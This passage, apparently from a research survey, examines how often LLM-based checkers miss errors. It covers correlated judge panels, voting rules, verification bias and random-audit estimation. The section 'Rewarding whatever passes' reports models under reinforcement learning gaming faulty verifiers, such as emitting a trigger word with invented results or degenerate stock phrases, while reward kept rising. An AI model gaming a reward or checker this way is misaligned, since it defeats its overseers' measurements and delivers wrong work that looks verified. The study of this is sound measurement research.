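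Finding the ceiling takes many more verdicts because an error that always passes is hard to distinguish from one that nearly always passes. Han simulated two checkers. One passed 10% of errors on every check. The other passed the same share of errors on 97% of checks, so enough checks would eventually catch them. Such an error has an 86% chance of passing five checks in a row, and with five verdicts per error the two checkers' results looked almost the same. Its chance of passing 50 in a row is only 22%, and with 50 verdicts per error Han correctly estimated the share of errors that always pass as 10% for the first checker and zero for the second.

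Even 50 verdicts are too few to distinguish an error that always passes from one that passes 99.9% of the time. The difference hardly matters for a pipeline that runs only a few checks, because either error will almost certainly get through.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

A panel of different models might make less correlated errors than repeated runs of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people.

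Kohli summarised the panel by its *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five of the judges would have supplied 1.96 effective votes. At the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would supply fewer than 2.6.

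All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, not 9.1%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

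The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli identified the best judge from the same labels used to score it, which slightly favours the single judge. Weighting the judges by their accuracy or estimating their individual error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel of independent judges.

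Using judges from different model families lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for same-family pairs to 0.39 for other pairs. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of the judges' shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity does not explain all of these errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

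These correlations can't be used directly in Han's formula because they cover errors on all items, whereas *ρ* describes verdicts on bad outputs only. The number of effective votes also depends on what is being measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested panels of 32 models on samples from the same three datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure. The same panels reproduced how people's answers divided among the options as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human answers per item did.

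### Rejecting on any, most or all verdicts

The effect of extra verdicts also depends on how the pipeline combines them. It can reject an output if any verdict is negative, if most are, or only if all are. If *k* independent verdicts each miss an error with probability *α*, the error passes the first rule with probability *α<sup>k</sup>* and the last with probability 1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The first rule reduces missed errors and increases false alarms, and the last does the opposite.

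*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared all three rules while testing Thought-ICS, a self-correction method in which the model writes its reasoning in separate steps and then checks its answer. If it rejects the answer, it looks for the first faulty step and regenerates everything from there. Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answered questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense, and gave either one or nine verdicts in each round.

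| Rule | False-negative rate | False-alarm rate | Right first answers spoiled | Wrong first answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Reject if any of nine rejects | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Reject if most reject | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Reject only if all nine reject | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

If the verdicts were independent, nine checks that each miss 31.7% of errors would all miss the same error 0.003% of the time, and a majority vote would miss 12% of errors. In fact, all nine missed the same error 5.4% of the time, and the majority vote missed 29.8% of errors. Some of this difference arises because the averages combine strong and weak models.

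The rules mostly moved the decision threshold. If we treat the averages as describing a single checker, its sensitivity *d′* was about 0.9 with one verdict and between 1.05 and 1.2 with nine. A majority vote of nine independent verdicts would have raised it to about 2.2.

Every rule spoiled a larger share of the right answers than it fixed of the wrong ones. The overall effect therefore depends on how many first answers were right. With more than about 37% right, all four versions would lower accuracy. False alarms also became more common in later rounds, so right answers that stayed in the loop were increasingly at risk. Samanta and colleagues' simple remedy was to return the first answer unless the model eventually accepted a revision. With this change, self-correction usually fixed more answers than it spoiled.

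Rejecting an output on any negative verdict works better when individual checks rarely raise false alarms. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Performance improved steadily with more checks under this rule but hardly changed under majority voting.

Their best method checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected the proof if any check found an error. Judging by GPT-5-mini's scores on 1,000 solutions, this reduced its false-negative rate from about 34% to 18% but raised its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

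Some of the false alarms were justified, so this may be more than the effect of a stricter threshold. The researchers read 20 of GPT-5-mini's false alarms and found that 10 identified critical errors the graders had missed, six identified minor errors and four were nonsense. The true improvement may therefore be larger than the measured one. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 false alarms were nonsense, so the same rule would reject many sound proofs.

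Majority voting helps when most errors would pass a single check less than half the time. Voting makes verdicts more consistent, so these errors become less likely to pass, but errors that usually pass a single check become even more likely to pass.

Both effects appear in Iyengar's analysis of data from eight model judges. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single such verdict raised the false-negative rate from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the false-negative rate by a quarter and made right answers 7% more likely to pass. The change also made a pipeline choosing among 16 candidate answers submit a right one 3.3 percentage points more often.

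In general, a majority vote lowers the residual error rate if it multiplies the pass rate of good outputs by a larger factor than the pass rate of bad ones. A small labelled set is enough to test this before paying for more verdicts.

### When extra checks are worth their cost

Each further check catches far fewer errors and takes far more calls per error. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and the checker raises no false alarms and has the false-negative rate and correlation from Han's first example. The second check covers the 9,300 outputs that passed the first and catches 147 more errors, at about 63 calls per error. The fifth check catches 17 more, at about 530 calls per error, and the tenth catches three, at about 2,900. If a missed error does as much harm as 500 calls cost, only the first four checks are worth running. False alarms would add to the cost and might justify stopping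 sooner.

When the budget for calls is fixed, repeated checks also leave less of it for generating candidates. Iyengar compared ways of dividing such a budget and found that always asking for nine verdicts was never the best.

A panel can be worthwhile even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they had about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel was more reliable than any of its members. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, a much larger difference than Kohli found. New families therefore added more to this panel than new prompts did. A panel also gives some protection against choosing a poor judge when the operator has no labelled data to identify the best one.

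The most accurate models do not necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two judges in each. In all eight cases, they found replacements that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made its errors more diverse. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain in accuracy might shrink or disappear on new items.

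Varying which part of an output is checked can help more than repeating the same check. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write and revise proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 12 repeated checks of the whole proof led to a score of 17 out of 42. Checking progressively smaller parts led to a score of 22, with about a quarter less computation. This was one attempt at six problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

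In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a model to check a proof. In one, the model checked the original proof. In the other, it rewrote the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked each module separately. They ran each method up to eight times and counted an error if any run reported it. On olympiad solutions and research papers with known errors, the modular check found more errors at the same *precision* (the share of reported errors that were real).

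An operator choosing between panels should count the known errors that every checker in a panel misses, since no voting rule can catch those. Correlations between pairs of checkers do not determine this number. For example, if three checkers each miss 50 of 100 errors and each pair has 25 misses in common, the number that all three miss could be 0 or 25. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same point about models that answer questions. On MATH-500, the 17 models tested all got the same 5.2% of problems wrong, about two and a half times the share that a statistical model based on their correlations predicted.

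## Why a pipeline's own records hide missed errors

A pipeline logs a missed error the same way it logs a correct pass. An operator therefore can't tell from the pipeline's own metrics whether the checker misses 5% of errors or 90%.

### The argument, step by step

1. After a rejection, someone or something looks at the output again. The generator revises it, a person reviews it, or a developer objects to a false alarm. Most passed outputs go straight to the user.
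2. A missed error is a passed output, so the pipeline records it as a success.
3. The usual metrics, such as the pass rate, the number of retries and the share of outputs sent to a person, all come from the checker's verdicts.
4. The false-negative rate depends on how many passed outputs are bad, and the verdicts don't contain that number.

In the running example, the checker rejected 1,050 of 10,000 outputs. Suppose experts examine all 1,050 and find that 600 are bad. If *x* of the 8,950 passed outputs are bad, the false-negative rate is *x*/(*x* + 600). The rate is 0% if none of the passed outputs are bad and 94% if all of them are. The true value of *x* is 400, but the log would look the same for any other value.

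Changes in the rejection rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose an update to the checker raises its false-negative rate from 40% to 80% and leaves its false-alarm rate at 5%. Rejections fall from 1,050 to 650. They would also fall to 650 if the checker stayed the same and the share of the generator's outputs that were bad dropped from 10% to 2.7%. Users receive 800 bad outputs in the first case and about 110 in the second.

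### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They need to compare it with a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but often only patients with a positive result get one. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test can be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. It can also be impossible. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) give the example of a scan for spreading cancer, where a doctor can biopsy a suspicious spot but has nowhere to take a biopsy from if the scan is clear. Similarly, a checker's rejection often includes a suspected fault, while a pass gives no indication of where to look.

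Calculating a test's accuracy only from patients who had the definitive test leads to *verification bias*, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical scan of 500 patients:

| | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
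|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal scan** | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| **Normal scan** | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan missed 5 of 55 cases, a false-negative rate of 9%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. The Begg and Greenes correction scales the counts for each scan result up to all patients with that result, which gives 50 missed cases out of 117, or 43%. The false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%.

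The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are typical of those who didn't. Even if that is true, the corrected rate can depend on a few cases. If two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had been diseased instead of five, the corrected false-negative rate would have been 23%, and if none had been, it would have been zero.

Researchers often overlooked this bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

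This bias is extreme when an operator examines only rejected outputs and relies on complaints to find errors in the rest. Suppose the checker catches 600 errors and misses 400, and users report 20 of the missed ones. The apparent false-negative rate is 20/620, or about 3%, when the true rate is 40%. The 3% looks plausible, although the same records also imply a false-alarm rate of 100%, which nobody would believe. That rate is 100% because the only good outputs anyone examined were ones the checker had rejected.

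The correction can't fix this estimate. All 20 passed outputs that anyone examined were bad, so scaling up from them would count all 8,950 passed outputs as bad and give a rate of 94%. The correction needs passed outputs chosen without knowing whether they were bad, as in a random audit.

### Complaints, reverted changes and incidents

An obvious objection is that complaints, reverted code changes and incidents come from outside the checker. They do, and a confirmed complaint proves that the checker missed an error. Twenty of them show that the false-negative rate in the example is at least 3%. Getting from this minimum to the actual rate requires the share *r* of missed errors that come to light:

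$$\text{apparent rate} = \frac{rm}{rm + (1-m)}$$

With a true rate *m* of 40%, the apparent rate is 3% if users report 5% of missed errors, 14% if they report a quarter and 25% if they report half. The operator can't work out this reported share, *r*, from the complaints alone, because that would require knowing how many errors went unreported.

*r* also varies from error to error. Users notice a crash more easily than a wrong figure in a long report, and they may miss an error for the same reason the checker did, because it looks plausible. Reverted changes are also an imperfect sign of missed errors, since a team may revert sound code because its plans changed, or fix a bug without reverting anything.

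Recent outputs have had less time than older ones to cause the trouble that reveals a missed error, so the apparent false-negative rate tends to fall towards the present even if the checker hasn't changed.

Medicine has a close parallel in *differential verification*, where patients with negative results get a weaker reference standard than those with positive ones. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether a simple elbow extension test could rule out a fracture. Its researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone the others after seven to ten days, recalling only those who met set criteria. But 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway.

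Using those X-rays, de Groot and colleagues estimated that the share of patients with negative results who had no fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% considered safe. This assumes that the 181 were typical of all patients with negative results. If doctors X-rayed the ones who worried them, the estimate is too low. Relying on complaints to find a pipeline's missed errors is an even weaker check than the telephone calls, because nobody contacts the users.

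### Second passes and second checkers

An operator who checks the passed outputs again with the same checker will mostly get the same verdicts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that repeating a model's approve-or-deny decision changed it in 14.7% of cases.

On questions from two of their medical image datasets, Jin and colleagues had the same model check each answer nine times and took the majority vote. In cases where every method they compared gave a verdict, the vote passed 76% of wrong answers. They ran the checks at temperature zero, so the nine votes had little chance to differ.

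A second checker finds some missed errors. The table below compares methods for rechecking the 8,950 passed outputs in the example, assuming that an expert examines everything they flag. Both second checkers have the same error rates as the first.

| Evidence about passed outputs | Missed errors found | Apparent false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | 20 | 3% |
| Same checker again, correlation 0.3 | 168 | 22% |
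| Different checker, independent errors | 240 | 29% |
| Everything | 400 | 40% |

The expert is essential because the second checkers also flag about 300 and 430 good outputs. Without an expert, the number of disagreements could exceed the number of missed errors.

If the checkers were independent, the operator could estimate how many errors both missed. The second checker would catch 360 of the 600 errors that the first one caught, or 60%, so the 240 errors it found among the passed outputs should be 60% of the total there. Dividing 240 by 0.6 gives the correct total of 400, which means both checkers missed 160. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

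This calculation underestimates the false-negative rate when both passes tend to miss the same errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second pass catches 72% of the errors that the first pass caught. Dividing 168 by 0.72 gives an estimated total of 233 errors and a false-negative rate of 28%. Errors that both passes tend to miss are underrepresented in both sets of catches, so disagreement between the passes gives at best a lower bound on the rate, unless separate evidence shows that the passes are independent.

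*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in cybersecurity benchmarks. The study flagged questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked the flagged questions. The study does not extrapolate the error rate among these questions to the full benchmarks, because they were not a random sample.

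Contradictory verdicts can reveal a checker's errors without any reference standard. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that the model Phi-4 had accepted and showed it a different answer to each question. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 pairs, one answer was yes and the other no, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of these, so at least one verdict in each of those 63 pairs must be wrong. This shows that Phi-4 is poor at checking answers to these questions, but it doesn't give the false-negative rate for ordinary outputs, because the researchers chose only pairs in which Phi-4 had already accepted one answer.

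### Training on what the checker rejects

Missed errors matter more when a pipeline uses the verifier's verdicts to train its generator. Rajput and colleagues tested a loop in which a cheap model, the *student*, answers every question and a verifier passes or rejects each answer. When the verifier rejects an answer, a *teacher* model answers the question again, and the student trains on the teacher's answer. If the verifier passes a wrong answer, the student never receives a correction for it.

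The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the student, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and grade-school word problems as the questions. In every round, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong according to the verifier, but between 14% and 32% were wrong according to the answer key. Without training, the true error rate stayed near 13%.

So the loop made the student worse, and the pipeline's own estimate didn't show it. Training also made a smaller student worse, and changing the teacher didn't help. When training continued on hard examples in an unfamiliar style, the students' output format broke down and their error rate rose to 100%.

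The internal estimate was almost certain to stay low because Rajput and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and stored its verdicts. The verifier therefore could not reject an answer it had already passed. The 3% presumably came only from the teacher's replacement answers.

This was a single training run, so another might turn out differently. The exact-match grading may also exaggerate the gap, because the training damaged the student's formatting. But formatting would have to explain nearly all of the gap for the 3% to be right, and nothing in the pipeline could show whether it did.

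Rajput and colleagues also conjecture that a loop that did improve the student would never eliminate its errors. Let *d* be the share of outputs that are bad and caught, and *u* the share that are bad and missed. In the running example, these start at 6% and 4%. Each round of training removes a fraction *c* of the caught errors. The student's general improvement also removes some missed errors, in proportion to a spillover *γ*:

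$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = u_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

Over many rounds, *d* shrinks to zero and *u* settles at *u*<sub>0</sub> − *γd*<sub>0</sub>. With no spillover, *u* stays at *u*<sub>0</sub>. Users in the example would keep receiving 4% bad outputs however long the training ran, and the checker's only rejections would be false alarms.

The evidence for the floor is a simulation in which a small classifier sorted inputs into ten classes. The verifier passed everything in a region covering 70% of the inputs, and the teacher was always right. Over eight rounds, averaged across 20 random seeds, the true error rate of delivered answers fell from 33% to a floor of 24.9%, while the internal estimate was about 4.6%. When the student also trained on answers the verifier had passed, the error rate ended at 29.6%. With a perfect verifier, the error rate was zero.

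Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that some floor follows almost automatically from a design that never corrects errors in the verifier's blind region. The spillover, which they estimate at *γ* = 0.83, is more informative. With that value, the formula gives a floor above zero only if the false-negative rate starts above about 45%, so the running example, at 40%, would have no floor. It is still unknown whether real models would have one, since none of the loops with real models improved the student.

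### Five rounds of revision

Feedback can also preserve errors when no training is involved. Jin and colleagues tested a loop of up to five rounds with their six medical image models, starting from 200 answers for each model and dataset. In each round, a fresh instance of the model judged the current answer, and the generator received the verdict and explanation before trying again.

Depending on the dataset, the loop accepted a wrong final answer in 66.9% to 96.0% of the cases where the initial answer was wrong. It corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of those cases. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, which implies that the loop also made about 8% to 15% of the initially right answers wrong.

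The prompt may have caused some of this damage, because it asked the generator to reconsider and provide a corrected answer whatever the checker's verdict. A pipeline that released an answer as soon as the checker passed it would put fewer right answers at risk, but it would also release most of the wrong ones.

Each extra round gave the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. It did so at least once for 87.7% of the questions that the model had initially got wrong. With MirageCheck, the stricter three-step check, this fell to 42.7%, and final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. MirageCheck stopped the loop from lowering accuracy on average, but did not make it effective at correcting answers. For MedGemma, however, the share of initially wrong answers with at least one missed error rose on three of the five datasets.

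### Rewarding whatever passes

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the checker misses an error, training rewards a bad answer. The harm depends largely on whether the model can learn to produce errors that the checker misses.

Random mistakes in test results do little damage to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers to the same task. With inversion rates up to 20%, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct results. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

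The model can still learn because training compares each answer with others in its group. If a fraction *p* of groups have inverted results, the average learning signal is (1 − 2*p*) times the clean one, which is weaker but still points in the right direction as long as *p* is below one half. This reasoning doesn't extend to a shared blind spot. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up, and they say their experiment does not model persistent blind spots.

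Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted persistent faults in a verifier for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the trigger word was instead "Certainly", which a model can add to a sound solution, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

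A low false-negative rate before training did not prevent failure later. Another version of the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and its false-negative rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the internal score was very high just as the model stopped learning. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the initial false-negative rate was lower but the final result was worse.

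False alarms were less harmful in these experiments. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and one of the two models avoided the rejections by answering in Chinese.

Less artificial checkers have produced similar failures. Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted whether each test would pass. The predicted scores rose during training, while the score on real tests peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, the score on real tests peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when the real tests were the checker. Each checker was used in only one run, and the predicted and real scores came from different problems, so the results don't prove that the model being trained learned to exploit the smaller checker.

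Gupta and Joshi's survey includes clearer cases. In one, a language model judge accepted the opening of an argument with no argument after it, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained against it became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, training rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

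Some persistent errors do little harm because the model doesn't learn to exploit them. The survey describes weak test suites that raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. The pipeline's own metric was wrong, but the model was no worse. Training on the model's own mistakes as if they were right answers, which is closer to a shared blind spot, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

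This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier in every tenth training step was mostly enough to prevent accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing the collapse caused by the "python" fault required one in every second step. In most cases, the faulty verifier's false-negative rate still rose to 100%, because the model kept the behaviour that triggered the fault and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

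## Estimating the rate from a random audit

A pipeline's records don't show how many of the outputs that passed were bad, but labeling a random sample of them can provide an estimate. Labels from the rejected outputs can't replace that sample, however many there are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any filter that sends some items to review and leaves the rest unread. In a release pipeline, the unread items are the outputs that passed.

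### The basic design

1. Write down what makes an output bad, and choose a period to audit, preferably one in which nobody changed the generator, the checker or their prompts.
2. List every output from that period with the checker's verdict, and count the passes and rejections. If the pipeline revises drafts, it has to keep the rejected ones for this.
3. Draw one random sample from the passes and another from the rejections.
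4. Shuffle the two samples together and remove the verdicts, along with any comments by the checker.
5. Have experts label each output good or bad by the written standard.
6. For each pool, multiply the share of bad outputs in the sample by the size of the pool. The results are the estimated numbers of missed and caught errors.
7. Divide the missed errors by the missed and caught errors together.

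In the running example, suppose the experts label 400 of the 8,950 passes and 200 of the 1,050 rejections:

| | Outputs | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 8,950 | 400 | 18 (4.5%) | 403 |
| **Rejected** | 1,050 | 200 | 114 (57%) | 599 |

The estimated false-negative rate is 403/(403 + 599), or about 40%. Without the scaling step, verification bias would lower the estimate to 18/132, or 14%.

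Random selection is essential because, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the labels establish little without it. Finding 18 bad outputs among 400 labelled passes proves only that the pool contains between 18 and 8,568 of them, since the other 8,550 could all be good or all be bad. Random selection makes it likely that the unlabelled outputs resemble the labelled ones. Choi and colleagues also simulated thousands of audits on exam questions with known answers to test how well a partial audit estimates a model's accuracy. The estimates had almost no bias, and with 200 labels the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points.

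Shuffling matters because the two pools contain very different shares of bad outputs. Dimm warns in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that reviewers who read such samples separately may judge borderline cases differently in each. If they become more forgiving while reading passed outputs, the audit will undercount missed errors. Shuffling doesn't prevent the auditors' other mistakes.

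### An interval for the rate itself

An interval for the false-negative rate has to allow for chance in both samples. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, derives a standard error for *recall*, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. If we replace relevant documents with bad outputs, recall is one minus the false-negative rate, so the two have the same standard error. With *M* for the estimated number of missed errors and *C* for the number caught, it is

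$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{C^2\,\text{Var}(M) + M^2\,\text{Var}(C)}}{(M+C)^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(M) = N^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of passes, *n* the number labelled and *p* the share of those that are bad. Var(*C*) is the same expression for the rejections.

In the example, *M* has a standard error of about 91 outputs and *C* has one of about 33. The standard error of the false-negative rate is then 5.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 29% to 51%.

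The false-negative rate depends on the number of caught errors as well as missed ones, and an interval for the passed pool alone leaves out the caught errors. Such an interval would look much more precise, with a residual error rate of 4.5%, give or take 2 points. But 2 points of the 8,950 passed outputs is about 180 outputs, which is a lot next to 403 missed errors.

Combining two small samples can give a nearly useless estimate when bad outputs are rare. Dimm describes earlier proposals to estimate recall from two samples of 385 documents each. In a simulation where 1% of documents were relevant, such estimates could be off by 25 percentage points or more, while their proponents expected an error of about 5 points.

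Nearly all the uncertainty in the example comes from the passes. Labelling every rejection would narrow the interval only from ±10.9 points to ±10.6, but labelling 1,600 passes instead of 400 would narrow it to ±5.6. Sampling suspicious passes at a higher rate, with weights to correct for it, can reduce the number of labels needed.

The formula becomes unreliable when the audit finds only a few missed errors. Webber gives an example in which a search misses 75% of the relevant documents, but only 3% of the unretrieved documents are relevant. With samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimated share missed averages 69%. If the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that the search missed nothing.

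Webber instead recommends a simulation that repeatedly draws a plausible number of relevant documents for each pool, given what the sample contained, and calculates recall each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

### Exact intervals and the clean audit

For a single pool, an *exact binomial interval* works even with very small counts. Its upper end is the share of bad outputs in the pool at which a sample would contain as few as the audit found, or fewer, only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the share at which a sample would contain that many or more only 2.5% of the time. For 18 bad outputs in a sample of 400, the interval runs from 2.7% to 7.0%.

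Exact intervals are somewhat wider than necessary on average, but they don't fail at low counts. Webber found that, for samples of 20, exact 95% intervals contained the true share 97.7% of the time on average, compared with 85.1% for the usual symmetric intervals.

One can also combine exact limits from the two pools to bound the false-negative rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive bounds of this kind for recall, and a simple version uses the pessimistic limit for each pool. In the example, at most 7.0% of passes are bad, which is about 628 missed errors, and at least 49.8% of rejections are bad, which is about 523 caught errors. The false-negative rate is then at most 55%. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

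If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no bad ones, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit is of interest. A pool in which a share *u* is bad produces a clean sample with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad u \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no bad ones, the share of bad outputs overall could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*).

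If an audit of 300 passes finds no errors, the residual error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 90 bad outputs among 8,950. The checker's false-negative rate also depends on how many errors it caught. If it caught 600, the rate is at most about 13%. If it caught only 50, the rate could be as high as 90/140, or 64%, so a checker can miss most errors even when the audit finds none.

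Stronger assurance takes many more labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out *m* or more missed items among *N* unread ones takes a number of labels roughly proportional to *N*/*m*, no matter how the auditor chooses which items to label. In the example, ruling out 90 or more missed errors takes just under 300 clean labels, and ruling out ten or more takes about 2,300, a quarter of all the passes.

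Literature reviews that use automatic screening have the same problem, because nobody reads the papers that the screening discards. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design benchmarks, kept 14,767 papers. Its author later checked shuffled samples of kept and discarded papers with the screening labels hidden. None of the 200 papers sampled from the largest discarded pool was eligible, but if they were a simple random sample, as many as 1.5% of the 980,323 papers in that pool could be. That is about 14,600 papers, almost as many as the survey kept. The survey reports the counts without extrapolating from them.

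Finding one missed item doesn't narrow the range much either. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), another literature review, audited 207 papers that a model had excluded and found one that belonged in the review. The exact interval for the share wrongly excluded is 0.01% to 2.66%. Applied to the 1,860 exclusions that nobody checked, that is an estimated nine missed papers, with a range from about zero to 50.

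The review then considers whether the missed papers could change its conclusions. About half the papers that reach full-text screening qualify, so nine missed papers would mean about four more studies, which could be enough to reverse its narrowest finding, a majority of 42 out of 83. This calculation uses only the central estimate of nine. At the upper end of the interval, 50 missed papers would mean about 24 more studies.

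Finding no errors in part of a long output is also weak evidence that the whole output is error-free. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider a document with 80 claims, two of which are false. An auditor who checks five claims at random finds nothing wrong 88% of the time. If half of all 80-claim documents have no errors and the other half have two false claims each, a clean check raises the chance that a document is error-free from 50% to 53%. Raising it to 80% would require checking 40 claims. An auditor who labels long outputs therefore has to read each one in full, even if that means auditing fewer of them.

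Dimm shows why it works badly to approve a checker only if the sample of passes contains no bad outputs. Suppose an operator wants at most a 2.5% chance of approving a checker with a false-negative rate above 30%. If 1% of outputs are bad, this takes a sample of about 1,200 passes with no bad output among them. But a checker with a false-negative rate of 10%, much better than required, would fail this test about 70% of the time.

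An operator who then keeps drawing new samples until one is clean loses the protection that the original test gave. A checker with a false-negative rate of exactly 30% has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten.

### How many labels to plan for

For a single pool, the number of labels needed to estimate a share *p* within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

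$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Choi and colleagues use the same formula, written in terms of the target standard error. Under this formula, estimating a residual error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point requires 3.84 × 0.0099/0.000025, or about 1,520 labels. If the pool held only 8,950 passes, about 1,300 labels would be enough, because the sample would cover a substantial part of the pool.

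The planner has to guess *p* in advance. If the true rate is 3%, the same 1,520 labels give a margin of about 0.9 points instead of 0.5. A guarantee that holds for any *p* avoids the guess, but Choi and colleagues' version would need about 74,000 labels for a 0.5-point margin.

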